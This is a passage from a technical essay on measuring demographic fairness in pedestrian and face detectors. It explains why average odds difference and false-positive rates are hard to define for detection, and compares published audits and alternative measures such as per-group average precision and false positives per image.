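Bellamy and colleagues define a favourable label as one that gives the recipient an advantage, such as not being arrested. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) likewise points out that a positive classification may be bad for the person, as when it means rejecting an application. The auditor has to decide which outcome is the benefit, which depends on who is using the detector and for what.

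The surveillance case is plausible. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023) examined computer-vision papers and the patents that cite them, and found that 90% of the documents its annotators read enable the extraction of data about humans, and 68% enable the extraction of data specifically about human bodies and body parts. These figures do not show how often anyone uses a pedestrian detector to watch people.

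If a miss is treated as the favourable outcome, SPD is the unprivileged group's miss rate minus the privileged group's. For YOLOX it is +29.83 points, which makes children the favoured group.

EOD is harder to translate because it also needs a favourable true label. If an auditor recoded only the prediction and left Y = 1 to mean a real pedestrian, EOD would also be +29.83, so the two metrics would still be equal. But being a pedestrian is a poor criterion for who should escape a camera, because it does not distinguish people whom the police have a good reason to look for from everybody else.

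The auditor could instead recode the label and the prediction together, as Bellamy and colleagues do for reoffending. The favourable label would then be "no pedestrian here", which is not the true label of any case in the scored set. Computing EOD would require dividing by zero, while SPD would still be +29.83. So the proof holds only if every true label is the same and that label is the one the auditor calls favourable.

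YOLOX could bring SPD to zero in different ways, and whether each is desirable depends on whether the detector is in a car or on a police camera. If it found children as often as it finds adults, it would detect about 176 more of the 591 children. That would be a clear improvement in a car, but on a police camera it would put more children under observation. YOLOX could also close the gap by missing about 5,800 more adults, which would be dangerous in a car but might be welcome on a police camera.

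Training for parity can lower the better-served group's rate. In one of the census models that Rivas and Frank trained, a moderate limit reduced the share of men who received a positive prediction by 8.39 points and raised the share of women who did by only 0.95.

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) is a satire that takes this problem to an extreme. A company uses computer vision and social media data to pick out lonely old people, whom its drones collect and turn into food. An audit finds that the program selects 44.6% of white cisgender men but only 1.1% of white non-binary people. After the engineers collect more varied data and retrain it, the rate for white non-binary people rises to 41.2%, while the rate for white cisgender men, the group it had selected most often, stays at 44.6%. The paper presents this as a far fairer result, although the program now selects more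 people for slaughter.

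## Why average odds cannot be computed directly, and what its absence hides

Average odds difference (AOD) is the only one of the three metrics that compares false positives, so it could give an auditor information that the gap in miss rates does not. Pedestrian audits still omit it, for different reasons. Li and colleagues define AOD but then drop it because the "non-pedestrians" in their images may include pedestrians they had excluded from scoring. Khoshkdahan and colleagues call it inapplicable because a false detection contains no person and therefore has no group label. Pathiraja and colleagues treat a detector's true negatives as undefined, which rules out any false-positive rate (FPR). An evaluator can work around some of these obstacles, but false detections would still have no group label.

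### Empty boxes have no natural count

The denominator of an FPR includes true negatives, and the usual objection to computing one for a detector is that an image contains infinitely many places where the detector rightly draws no box. *Defect Detection in Photolithographic Patterns Using Deep Learning Models* (2025), which is about microchip defects, advises against any metric that relies on true negatives. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) leaves out true negatives for the same reason, even though it matches boxes by the distance between their centres instead of by their overlap, so changing the matching rule doesn't solve the problem.

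The number of possible boxes in an image is finite if their edges must fall on whole pixels. Pathiraja and colleagues do write "finitely many", though they probably meant "infinitely many". With whole-pixel edges, a 640 by 480 pixel image, the size Dollár and colleagues used in Los Angeles, has room for about 24 billion different boxes. If the evaluator allows only boxes that are at least 50 pixels tall and 0.41 times as wide as they are high, about 52 million remain. Nothing in the image makes either count more correct, yet the same false positives give a false positive rate about 450 times larger with the smaller count.

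Most of these boxes are near-copies of one another. Suppose a detector returns one box on a lamp post. Many other boxes cover the same lamp post, shifted by a pixel or two, and the evaluator would count them all as true negatives because the detector did not return them. The detector may well have proposed several of them before non-maximum suppression removed them as duplicates. It would get credit for rejecting a lamp post that it had mistaken for a person.

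An evaluator could instead count only the places the detector considered. Many detectors start from a fixed set of candidate boxes, called anchor boxes, and score each one. Blei, Jourdan and Gählert (2022), in *Identifying Out-of-Distribution Samples in Real-Time for Safety-Critical 2D Object Detection*, explain that this works badly because an image may have tens of thousands of anchor boxes and only a few real objects, so the FPR is close to zero even at a low confidence threshold. With 30,000 anchor boxes, the three false positives in the worked example would give an FPR of 0.0001. The number of boxes also grows with image size, so the FPR can change even if the detector makes the same mistakes.

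Counting anchor boxes would also make detectors hard to compare. CSP, one of the eight detectors that Li and colleagues audited, has no anchor boxes because it locates pedestrians by their centre points. The older detectors that Dollár and colleagues tested slid a window across the image at many sizes, and some used more sizes than others. A detector that checked more windows would have more true negatives, and so a lower FPR for the same number of false positives.

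### False alarms and empty places have no group

Even if everyone agreed on how many negatives an image contains, the auditor would still have to divide them, and the false positives, between the groups. This was easy for loans because the people who would default had ages. For a detector, calculating AOD requires knowing how often it marks things that are children but not pedestrians, and a street contains hardly any. Posters and statues of children come closest, but the CityPersons evaluation ignores them, and an auditor would learn little about how well a detector protects children from how it handles posters.

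Khoshkdahan and colleagues face the same difficulty with posture, since a lamp post has no elbows to bend.

Some false positives lie close to a person, and an auditor could assign them to that person's group. In the worked example, the duplicate box would go to the adults and the misplaced box to the children. But the misplaced box also caused a miss for the child, so AOD would count the same error twice, once as a lower true-positive rate (TPR) and once as a higher FPR.

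The box on the lamp post would need another rule to assign it to a group. The auditor might use the nearest pedestrian's group, or whichever group is more common in the image. Neither rule works on an image without pedestrians, and about half the frames in the Los Angeles video have none. Leaving those frames out would ignore false alarms on empty streets, which can also make a car brake. Pathiraja and colleagues avoid part of the problem by using only images in which everyone has the same skin-tone label, but this discards all the mixed scenes.

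A neural network could predict a group for a lamp post that the detector mistook for a pedestrian, but the prediction could not be checked, because a lamp post has no group. *RESFL* (2025), a method for training models on data held in separate places, includes a privacy test in which a small network predicts a person's group from the detector's internal representation of that person. The test uses only detections that match a real person, so each prediction can be compared with a correct answer. For its fairness metrics, *RESFL* uses only the groups' TPRs and counts a correct detection as the favourable outcome.

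### Excluded pedestrians can look like false alarms

Li and colleagues' stated reason for dropping AOD is easier to address. They labelled only the "reasonable" subset of pedestrians, and a detection of anyone else counts as a false positive if the evaluator deleted that person's ground-truth box.

This could especially distort comparisons between adults and children. With the Los Angeles camera, an adult 27 metres away is tall enough in the image to count, but a child standing beside them is not. A detector that found both would get a true positive for the adult and a false positive for the child. If the auditor assigned false positives to the nearest group, a detector that was good at finding distant children would appear to raise more false alarms around children.

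The evaluator can solve most of this problem by marking the child's box "ignore" instead of deleting it. Dollár and colleagues published this rule in 2009, long before Li and colleagues' audit. So the exclusion of some pedestrians was not enough reason to give up AOD, although giving it up was still the right decision.

The repair works only if annotators marked the excluded person, and Dollár and colleagues say that annotators have trouble identifying people reliably below 30 pixels. It can also hide real false positives. For example, a box on a lamp post in the middle of an ignored crowd would probably match the crowd's box and not be counted.

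The number of false positives also depends on how the evaluator treats detections outside the size limits. Dollár and colleagues considered letting these detections match scored pedestrians and then removing the unmatched ones without penalty. A detector could raise its score under this rule by producing many boxes just below the minimum size, since some might match a pedestrian and the rest would be removed. Dollár and colleagues chose instead to discard detections far outside the range before matching. This prevents the problem, but unmatched boxes just below the minimum size then count as false positives.

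None of these rules gives an empty stretch of pavement an age, or determines how many empty stretches there are.

### How the number of negatives changes AOD

Some arithmetic shows what would happen if an auditor pressed on anyway. Suppose a detector finds 80% of children and 90% of adults, so that equal opportunity difference (EOD) is −0.10. Suppose also that the auditor has found some way to assign the false positives, and that 60 go to the children and 20 to the adults. If N is the number of negatives in each group, including those the detector marked by mistake, the FPRs are 60/N and 20/N. The version of AOD with absolute values is then:

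absolute AOD = ½ × (40/N + 0.10)

The detector's behaviour is the same in every row of the following table. Only the auditor's choice of N differs.

| Negatives per group | Difference in FPR | Absolute AOD | Signed AOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.25 | +0.15 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.052 | −0.048 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00004 | 0.05002 | −0.04998 |

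As N grows, the FPR term shrinks towards zero and absolute AOD approaches 0.05, which is half of EOD. The metric would then barely reflect false positives. With a million negatives, if the detector made ten times as many false positives, with 600 assigned to the children and 200 to the adults, absolute AOD would rise only from 0.05002 to 0.0502.

YOLOX's miss rates differ by 29.83 percentage points between age groups. If the auditor counted enough empty boxes, its absolute AOD would be about 14.9 points, half its EOD, only because AOD averages the miss-rate gap with a false-positive-rate gap close to zero. A reader who did not know this might also think the smaller number meant the detector was fairer.

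The signed version is worse because its sign depends on N, the number of negatives per group. It is positive when N is 100, zero when N is 400, and negative when N is 1,000 or more.

Larger images would have a similar effect. If an evaluator counted anchor boxes at a fixed spacing, doubling an image's width and height would roughly quadruple the number of boxes. An N of 1,000 would become 4,000, and absolute AOD would fall from 0.07 to 0.055 even if the detector made the same mistakes.

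How the auditor divides the negatives between the groups matters as much as the total. With 3,000 negatives for the children and 1,000 for the adults, both FPRs would be 0.02 and the gap between them would disappear. If the split were reversed, the FPRs would be 0.06 for the children and about 0.007 for the adults, a wider gap than with equal shares.

### Why a fixed set of windows was not the answer

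Older tests on cropped windows had a fixed number of negatives. Dalal and Triggs, who popularised an early pedestrian detection method called HOG, proposed a version with positive windows centred on pedestrians and negative windows taken from images without any. One test set from the carmaker Daimler had about 1,600 pedestrians and 10,000 negative windows, and another, NICTA, had about 6,900 and 50,000. Anyone who used the same set had the same denominator, so FPRs were easy to calculate and compare.

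Because the negative windows came from images without people, they could not contain excluded pedestrians either. Per-window testing removed two of the obstacles to AOD, but the windows still had no demographic group. An auditor could divide them by place, as in the example of the two neighbourhoods, but not by age or sex, because they contained no people.

Dollár and colleagues had a different reason for rejecting per-window testing. Its results correlate weakly with results on whole images. The PoseInv detector did better than the ChnFtrs detector on cropped windows, but on the full images containing the same pedestrians, PoseInv had a log-average miss rate of 80%, compared with 22% for ChnFtrs.

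They gave several explanations. A detector running on a whole image must examine windows that contain only a leg, or a person at the wrong scale, and these can cause false positives. Negative windows from images without people do not test for these errors. A detector can also miss a pedestrian who is slightly off-centre in every window it examines, or lose a correct box during non-maximum suppression. Cropped positive windows are already centred on the person, so they do not test for these errors either.

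Some classifiers had learned to use flaws in the test. If the evaluator crops the positive and negative windows by different procedures, their edges may look different, and a classifier can separate them without learning much about people. The original Shapelet detector was among the best in the per-window results, but on full images it missed 85% of pedestrians at a setting that allowed one false positive per image. Wojek and Schiele's corrected reimplementation missed 50% on full images, but it fell to the bottom of the per-window results.

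The case for testing on full images seems even stronger with newer detectors. YOLO models, for example, process the entire image in one pass and return boxes directly, so a test on separate windows would not reflect how a car uses them. Returning to cropped windows for the sake of AOD would make the test of detection worse, and the false positives would still have no age or sex.

### What an audit based on EOD leaves out

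Without AOD, an auditor can compare missed pedestrians across groups but not false positives. The audit would therefore not show whether a detector had closed the gap in miss rates by raising more false alarms where the badly served group is common.

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 images of streets near schools, containing 1,000 children, and 1,000 images of streets near offices, containing 1,000 adults. The original detector finds 600 of the children and 900 of the adults. One team retrains it on better pictures of children. Another team leaves it mostly unchanged but makes it accept much weaker evidence of a person whenever the background looks like a school.

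| | Original | Better at recognising children | More boxes near schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children found, of 1,000 | 600 | 900 | 900 |
| Adults found, of 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| EOD | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| False positives per image near schools | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| False positives per image near offices | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

EOD is 0 for both new detectors. The second team's version now produces 2,000 false positives near schools instead of 100, and an audit that reported only EOD would not show this increase.

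A detector trained with a penalty for unequal miss rates could learn such a rule without engineers building it in. It could associate school railings or playgrounds with a higher chance of a child, and accept weaker evidence there. This is partly reasonable, since children are more common near schools. But it is different from learning what a child looks like, and it may not help detect a child in an unexpected place, such as beside a motorway.

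AOD might have revealed the difference if the auditor had assigned each type of street to a group. With ten possible places for a pedestrian in each image, there would be 10,000 negatives per group. The second team's detector would have FPRs of 0.20 near schools and 0.01 near offices, giving an absolute AOD of 0.095. With 1,000 places per image, absolute AOD would be about 0.001, which most readers would take for equality. Losing AOD therefore matters less than it first appears, because with a realistic number of empty boxes it would not have revealed the problem either. Comparing false positives per image shows the problem directly, and other substitutes can also show it without a count of negatives.

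Even a perfectly measured AOD would not show that a detector was usable. A detector that marked every region of every image as a pedestrian would score 0 on all three metrics, because every group's TPR and FPR would be 1, but a car that braked for every detection could never move. An auditor therefore also needs the overall error rates.

Benchmarks guard against such a detector by plotting miss rates against false positives per image. Dollár and colleagues prefer this for cars because there is usually a limit on acceptable false positives per image, regardless of the number of pedestrians. The limit has to be strict because, at 30 images a second, even one false positive in every ten images means three a second. A car can filter out many of these by comparing successive images.

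### Misses, false alarms and sudden braking

One possible objection is that false positives hardly matter for fairness, because a missed pedestrian can die while a false alarm only slows the car. Pathiraja and colleagues largely take this view. They accept that braking suddenly for a nonexistent pedestrian can cause an accident, but they put more weight on finding people because a miss is more likely to lead to a direct collision with a pedestrian. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also concludes that misses probably affect safety more. It adds that relatively few of an object detector's false positives come from confusing an object with the background, so the extra boxes are generally not completely wrong.

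Another argument for the reply is that averaging children's higher miss rate with a higher rate of false alarms around them would combine harms to different people. A lender's error affects the applicant, but when a car brakes for a lamp post, the people at risk are mainly its passengers and whoever is driving behind it. Children near a school might even be a little safer if cars slowed down there for no reason, so a higher rate of false alarms around children is not clearly an injustice to them.

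These seem good reasons to put the difference in miss rates first in an audit, but they do not justify leaving out false positives. In the example, the second team's detector found 300 more children than the original and raised 1,900 more false alarms, or about six for each extra child. Missing a child probably does more harm than six false alarms, especially if most of the alarms last for a single image, so the change probably makes the car safer. But the first team's detector found the same 300 children with no extra false alarms, and an auditor who had only EOD could not tell that it was better.

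As a detector's confidence threshold falls, each extra child it finds also comes with more false alarms. Suppose the second team lowered its threshold again and found 50 more children but raised 50,000 more false alarms. That would be 1,000 false alarms for each child, and many would be boxes on empty road, the kind most likely to make a car brake unnecessarily. Raising the threshold would not necessarily remove them all. In simulated fog, Pathiraja and colleagues saw false alarms with confidence scores as high as 0.8, above the highest threshold that Khoshkdahan and colleagues used in their audit.

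False alarms can also lead to misses. If a car brakes too often for people who are not there, its engineers are likely to raise the confidence threshold or make the car wait for more evidence before it reacts. Either change could make it brake too late for some real pedestrians, and the children it had only just begun to detect would be among the first it missed again.

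## Ways to compare false positives between groups

A false positive has no age, sex or skin tone, so an auditor has to link it to a group in some other way. Researchers have calculated average precision for each group, used only images in which everyone belongs to one group, and simulated a town with only one kind of pedestrian. None of these methods needs a count of empty boxes, but each requires an assumption about which false positives to assign to which group.

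### Average precision by group

Average precision combines recall, the usual name for the true-positive rate in object detection, with precision, the share of detections that are correct:

precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

*Detect Faces Efficiently* (2021), a survey of face detectors, describes how to calculate average precision. The evaluator calculates precision and recall for the most confident detection, then for the top two, and so on down the list. Average precision is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve. If the evaluator keeps every box, the list for the example image with two adults and a child is as follows.

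| Boxes counted | Last box added | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | taller adult | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | shorter adult | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | taller adult, again | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | child, out of place | 2/4 | 2/3 |
| 5 | lamp post | 2/5 | 2/3 |
| 6 | bush | 2/6 | 2/3 |

To get the area, the evaluator adds up the precision at each correct detection and divides by the number of real pedestrians, which gives (1 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.67. (Many benchmarks smooth the curve first, which changes the figure a little.) If the child's box had been in the right place, it would have been a third correct detection, fourth in the list, with a precision of 3/4. Average precision would then have been 0.92, with the duplicate box on the taller adult accounting for the missing 0.08. The lamp post and the bush don't lower the score, because false positives ranked below the last correct detection have no effect,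 however many there are.

Average precision also combines missed pedestrians and false positives into one score. A detector that finds 90% of a group with no false positives scores 0.90. A detector that finds everyone in the group, but with one false box in every ten throughout its ranked list of detections, also scores 0.90. Two groups can therefore have the same average precision but very different numbers of false positives.

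Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, used average precision to compare pedestrian detection by skin tone. They took images from BDD100K, a set of driving scenes from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area, and sorted people into a lighter group (types 1 to 3 on the Fitzpatrick scale, which grades skin by how it reacts to the sun) and a darker one (types 4 to 6). Annotators could not label small figures consistently, so Wilson and colleagues labelled and evaluated only people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels (about 156 pixels tall for a box of typical shape). This left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people in the validation images.

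The paper tests eight models that other researchers had trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The table gives the average precision of the eight models, in per cent. The rows for BDD100K's training images come from the paper's appendix. Those images were also a fair test, since the models had not been trained on them.

| Images | People, lighter / darker | IoU 0.5, lighter / darker | IoU 0.75, lighter / darker |
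|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 387 / 100 | 92.0 / 91.4 | 67.1 / 55.9 |
| Training | 2,724 / 789 | 90.7 / 93.2 | 62.0 / 62.2 |
| Training, without partly hidden people | 1,855 / 570 | 94.6 / 95.1 | 68.6 / 65.1 |

On the validation images, the two groups' scores were almost equal at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and 11.2 points apart at 0.75. Wilson and colleagues warn that the samples are small. They calculate that one model's average precision is accurate only to within 17 points for the darker group and 8 for the lighter group, at 95% confidence. Averaging eight models doesn't help much, because all eight were tested on the same 100 people. They estimate that an auditor would need about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned pedestrians to confirm a true gap of 5 points.

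The warning was justified, because the gap at 0.75 disappeared on the training images, which contain about seven times as many people. A 3.5-point gap returned when Wilson and colleagues excluded partly hidden people. They write in the main text that the pattern persists on the training images, which is hard to reconcile with their appendix.

### Whose score a false positive lowers

Wilson and colleagues explain how they handled people who appear small in the image, but not which group a false positive on the background, such as a box on a lamp post, counts against. The simplest rule would count every unmatched box against both groups, which would lower the smaller group's precision more. Suppose a detector found 90% of each group, 348 people in the lighter group and 90 in the darker one, and also drew 40 boxes on lamp posts and bins. Precision would be 348/388, or 0.90, for the lighter group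 and 90/130, or 0.69, for the darker one, even though the detector treated the two groups identically. The near-equal scores at an IoU of 0.5 suggest that the eight models drew few confident boxes on the background, or that the scoring software did not count them this way.

Raising the IoU threshold to 0.75 adds another source of false positives. A detection that overlaps a person with an IoU of 0.6 is a hit under the looser threshold, but under the stricter one the person counts as missed and the detection counts as a false positive. When the evaluator scores the darker-skinned group, it marks the ground-truth boxes of lighter-skinned people as ignored, so a poorly placed detection on one of them should match the ignored box and be discarded. Dollár and colleagues' lenient rule for ignored boxes does this. If the software applied the ordinary IoU test instead, the detection would match no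 one and count as a false positive for the darker-skinned group. Because there are nearly four lighter-skinned people for every darker-skinned one, most of the darker-skinned group's false positives would then come from poorly placed detections on lighter-skinned people.

The training images are some evidence against this explanation. They had a similar ratio of lighter-skinned to darker-skinned people, about 3.5 to 1, so the same scoring flaw should have lowered the darker-skinned group's average precision there too. But it was no lower than the lighter-skinned group's. Chance seems a more likely cause of most of the 11-point gap.

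A tighter IoU threshold can still reveal a real difference. In *FACET*, Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) tested Faster R-CNN on a much larger set of photographs and measured only recall, which doesn't count false positives. The gap between the lightest and darkest of ten skin tones was 1.9 points at an IoU of 0.5 (98.4% against 96.5%) and 4.6 points at 0.75 (85.0% against 80.4%). For DETR, a newer detector, the gaps were 0.8 and 3.2 points. So detectors seem to place boxes a little less precisely on people with the darkest skin, at least in these photographs, though the gaps are much smaller than 11 points.

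Annotation habits also matter more at an IoU threshold of 0.75. Wilson and colleagues note that person boxes in BDD100K often include an umbrella or a suitcase, while those in COCO generally do not. A detector trained on COCO may therefore draw a good box around a person with a suitcase and have it counted as a false positive on BDD100K. If one group carries more luggage in the images, that group's average precision will be lower for reasons unrelated to skin tone.

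### Images that contain one group

Pathiraja and colleagues tried a more direct method on FACET, a set of 31,702 photographs with 49,551 labelled people. The labels rate skin tone on the Monk scale, from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). The researchers first ran DETR on the whole set and used only measures that don't count false positives. DETR detected people with lighter skin better, even when the researchers artificially darkened the images. Recall still generally favoured lighter skin when they drew 1,000 images at random for each tone.

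They then discarded every image in which the labelled people had different skin tones. They could count each false positive in the remaining images towards the one tone present, and so compare precision between tones. The gap reversed, with DETR now doing better on darker skin by every measure except its average confidence in correct detections. The reversal was clearer when they grouped tones 1 to 3 and tones 8 to 10.

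The choice of images must have changed the result, not the counting of false positives. Recall also reversed, and it doesn't depend on false positives.

Pathiraja and colleagues suspect that, in mixed scenes, the detector divides its boxes and its confidence unequally between people of different skin tones. That is possible, but the filter also changes which kinds of scene are compared. It keeps every image with one labelled person, but keeps an image with several only if they all belong to the same group. People from a rare group seldom appear only with each other, so nearly all of that group's remaining images show one person alone. A common group keeps more of its crowded scenes, where people hide one another.

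An invented example shows how large this effect could be. A dataset has 1,000 images of one person and 1,000 images of two. Lighter-skinned people make up 40% of the people in it and darker-skinned people 10%, and the pairs are random. The detector finds 98% of people who are alone and 90% of people in pairs, whatever their skin tone.

| | Lighter | Darker |
|---|---|---|
| One-person images kept | 400 | 100 |
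| Two-person images kept | 160 | 10 |
| People in them | 720 | 120 |
| Share of these people who are in pairs | 44% | 17% |
| People found | 680 | 116 |
| Recall | 94.4% | 96.7% |

The filter has produced a 2.2-point gap in favour of darker skin, even though the detector ignores skin tone. People in real photographs don't mix at random, so the effect in FACET may well be smaller. An auditor could check for this effect by comparing only images with exactly one labelled person, or by matching the groups on the number of people in the scene.

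Results from another dataset also suggest that the kind of scene matters. FHIBE, which Sony AI built from photographs taken with consent, shows "1 or 2 people" per image, according to its *data card*. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* reports that person detectors were more accurate for darker skin on FHIBE and for lighter skin on FACET. It traces detection accuracy to pose, whether people were hugging, the shape of the image and how much of the body was visible. For Faster R-CNN, the differences between skin tones were no longer statistically significant in images that showed most of the body.

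FACET is also poorly suited to counting false positives, because Gustafson and colleagues asked annotators to draw boxes only around people who fitted one of 52 categories, such as nurse, guitarist or backpacker. If a detector correctly finds a passer-by who fits none of them, the detection counts as a false positive. The filter for "single-tone" images also ignores the skin tones of people without boxes, so these images may contain several tones. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports only recall on FACET, and includes an example from another dataset, Phase, in which the detector correctly found a second person whom the annotators had left out. The precision figures that Pathiraja and colleagues calculated on FACET therefore partly measure how many bystanders each group's photographs contain. FHIBE avoids most of this problem, because its makers used an image generator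 to paint over people in the background who had not given consent.

### One kind of pedestrian in a simulated town

Pathiraja and colleagues concluded that a simulator would separate the causes better than photographs could. They used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to test ten types of pedestrian that differed in gender, body size and skin tone, filling a town with one type at a time. In each run, a car on autopilot drove around and took about 1,000 pictures, one every five seconds. They repeated the runs at five levels of fog. Because the simulator draws every pedestrian, it can also supply the true bounding boxes without leaving anyone unlabelled.

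Each run of the simulator contains only one group of pedestrians. Some false positives, such as a box on a lamp post, are not errors about that group. But the lamp posts are the same in every run, and Pathiraja and colleagues fixed the simulator's random seeds so that the runs would be nearly identical apart from the pedestrians. If the run with children has more false positives than the run with adults, the extra ones are therefore probably related to the children. They may be duplicate boxes or boxes slightly in the wrong place.

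Precision, which is true positives divided by all detections, can mislead an auditor who is comparing false positives between groups. It falls when a detector misses more people, even if its false positives stay the same. Pathiraja and colleagues use this measure but call it "average precision", a term that normally refers to the area under a precision-recall curve. Suppose a detector produces 100 false positives in each of two runs, and finds 900 adults in one and 600 children in the other. Precision is 0.90 for adults and 0.86 for children, but the gap comes entirely from the difference in misses. Comparing false positives per image would correctly show no difference.

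They also introduce two averages of the detector's confidence scores:

- Average true positive confidence (ATPC) = the mean confidence score of the correct detections
- Average false positive confidence (AFPC) = the mean confidence score of the false positives

A high ATPC is good because a car may not act on a detection it has little confidence in. A low AFPC is good because the car can then filter out false alarms by their scores. Neither average reflects the number of detections. A detector with a single false positive at 0.8 has an AFPC of 0.8. If it adds 99 more at 0.1, its AFPC drops to about 0.11, although the dangerous false alarm is still there. ATPC can also mislead, since a detector that misses all the hardest members of a group leaves only the easy ones in the average. This may be why ATPC favoured lighter skin in the single-tone photographs when recall favoured darker skin. The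 number of false positives above a fixed confidence score would be more informative than AFPC.

In the simulated town, Pathiraja and colleagues found that gender and skin tone made little difference, but the detector did worse on small bodies, meaning those of children. Their method can be used to compare false positives, but they tabulate only gaps in recall. The table gives the largest gaps they observed, in percentage points, with recall averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

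| Fog | Gender | Body size |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.71 | 9.45 |
| 25% | 2.73 | 7.85 |
| 50% | 2.42 | 5.14 |
| 75% | 1.43 | 3.24 |
| 100% | 2.27 | 4.95 |

The gaps mostly shrank as the fog thickened, but this is hardly an improvement in fairness, since detection got worse for everyone. The disadvantage for pedestrians with small bodies did not appear close to the car, where a miss matters most.

The skin-tone result is weaker than the others. CARLA had only about 50 pedestrian models, so Pathiraja and colleagues had one pedestrian figure for each skin tone, compared with three for each gender and body size. The figures wore similar clothes and showed skin only on the face and hands. Any difference between two of them could come from a jacket or a haircut, and finding no difference between two fully dressed figures is weak evidence about people in summer clothes. The researchers therefore left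 skin tone out of their table.

A town with one type of pedestrian also has no mixed groups, so an auditor cannot use it to test whether a child beside an adult gets a worse bounding box than a child alone. Pathiraja and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for their reversed result. An auditor could test for this effect by adding runs in which the same child walks with different companions.

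### How studies of face detectors handle false positives

Face detectors raise the same problem, and most studies that compare groups leave out false positives, including some whose wording suggests otherwise. *Enhancing Fairness in Face Detection in Computer Vision Systems* (Yang, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes its measure of bias as "equalized odds", which would require equal false-positive rates. The metric is the standard deviation of recall between groups, so it tests equal opportunity instead. Yang and colleagues leave out false positives because these have no demographic label and so, in their view, do not affect the gap between groups "in any meaningful way".

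Retraining a detector can still change how many false positives it produces, so that last step does not follow. Yang and colleagues tested training methods that reduced the spread in recall, in one case from 1.47 to 1.32 points, with overall recall almost unchanged. Their results do not show whether the retrained detectors also drew more boxes on things that were not faces.

*WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026) defines false positives but measures disparity with the same recall-based metric. The team labelled the perceived ethnicity and sex of every face in 16,256 images and trained a YOLOv5 detector. It found 76.0% of women's faces and 73.0% of men's, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.65. The paper reports the standard deviation of these two rates, 0.015, as the disparity. For two groups, the standard deviation is half the gap, so a reader has to double it to compare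 it with an equal opportunity difference. When the team trained the detector without any women, the disparity fell to 0.007, mainly because the detector found fewer women.

Moussi and colleagues' dataset is better suited than FACET to comparing false positives, although they do not make this comparison themselves. They removed any image with a face they could not label, so the remaining images should contain few unlabelled faces. A researcher could select the images that show only one group, match the groups on the number of faces, and count the false positives for each group. One person did all the labelling, so someone would need to check a sample of the labels first.

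*Are Face Detection Models Biased?* (Mittal, Thakral and colleagues, 2022) scored four detectors by the share of faces they found and did not count false positives. At an IoU of 0.5, MTCNN found 85.5% of female faces and 72.8% of male faces. Mittal and colleagues examined the errors of two of the better detectors and found that many of the boxes were good. The annotators had drawn loose boxes and the detectors tight ones, so the overlap fell below the threshold. This badly affected an image of small male faces, which pulled down the score for men. If the paper had included false positives, each of these good boxes would have counted as one, and the detectors would have appeared to raise false alarms on male faces.

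A few researchers include false positives in the comparison by using average precision. *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?* (2022) compares it between perceived genders on images with added noise. The differences were minimal on Adience and UTKFace and larger on MIAP, always to the disadvantage of people who looked masculine. According to counts from Gustafson and colleagues, UTKFace has about one person per image and MIAP about 4.5. A false positive in an image with one face can be assigned to that person's group, but when an image shows four or five people, who may belong to different groups, the result depends on the auditor's rule for assigning false positives. Crowded images are also harder for detectors, so the larger gaps on MIAP do not prove that the scoring rule caused them.

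### Choosing a comparison

Average precision is most useful for comparing two detectors on the same people, because group size and annotation practices then affect both detectors alike. Comparing groups requires a published rule for assigning unmatched boxes to groups. If the rule counts those boxes as false positives for every group, the groups must also be roughly equal in size. An auditor who suspects that a detector places its boxes less accurately on one group can get a clearer answer by comparing the groups' recall at IoU thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75, as in the FACET results.

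Simulation is a good way to test whether pedestrians themselves cause the false positives. If the detector draws two boxes on a child more often than on an adult, simulated runs that differ only in the pedestrian will show it. Photographs that each show only one group can test this with real people, provided that annotators have labelled everybody and the scenes are equally crowded.

Neither method would catch the detector in the earlier example that drew extra boxes near schools. The background caused those errors, so the right test is to count false positives per image in each kind of place, using images with nobody in them. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) reports such a count for detectors that search for missing people under trees. On 4,400 images without a person, at a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detector GLIP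 drew about 21 false person boxes per image and at least one in every image. It is good practice to report both the average and the share of images with a false box, because a few very bad scenes could produce a high average.

The same study checked which objects the false boxes overlapped. When three other detectors were set to find only people, between 63% and 79% of their false boxes overlapped belongings that annotators had marked. An auditor of street images could similarly count how many false boxes near schools fall on pushchairs and school bags, and how many fall on bare road. A detector that mistakes bags for children has a different fault from one that has learned to associate railings with children, and engineers would use different training images to correct each fault.

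## Choosing thresholds and testing whether a gap is real

A miss rate or a count of false positives applies only to the confidence threshold at which it was measured. Engineers call the threshold, together with the misses and false positives it produces, the detector's operating point. Equal opportunity difference (EOD) is the gap between two groups' miss rates, so it also applies to only one operating point. An auditor has to choose a threshold before measuring a gap, and then work out whether chance could have produced it.

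### The same detectors at four thresholds

The audit by Khoshkdahan and colleagues shows how much the threshold matters. They ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in 34,720 images from 31 European cities. Five were designed to detect pedestrians. The other three were versions of YOLOv12, a general-purpose detector: a small model (S), a large model (X), and a copy of S that the team trained further on pedestrian images.

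The dataset marks 17 joints on each body and records which are hidden. The team used these points to sort people by formula. Legs count as together if neither knee bends by more than 12 degrees and the legs are not spread apart. Elbows count as bent if at least one bends by 90 degrees or more, so someone who bends neither elbow past 80 degrees goes into the "straight" group. People facing within 60 degrees of the camera count as seen from the front.

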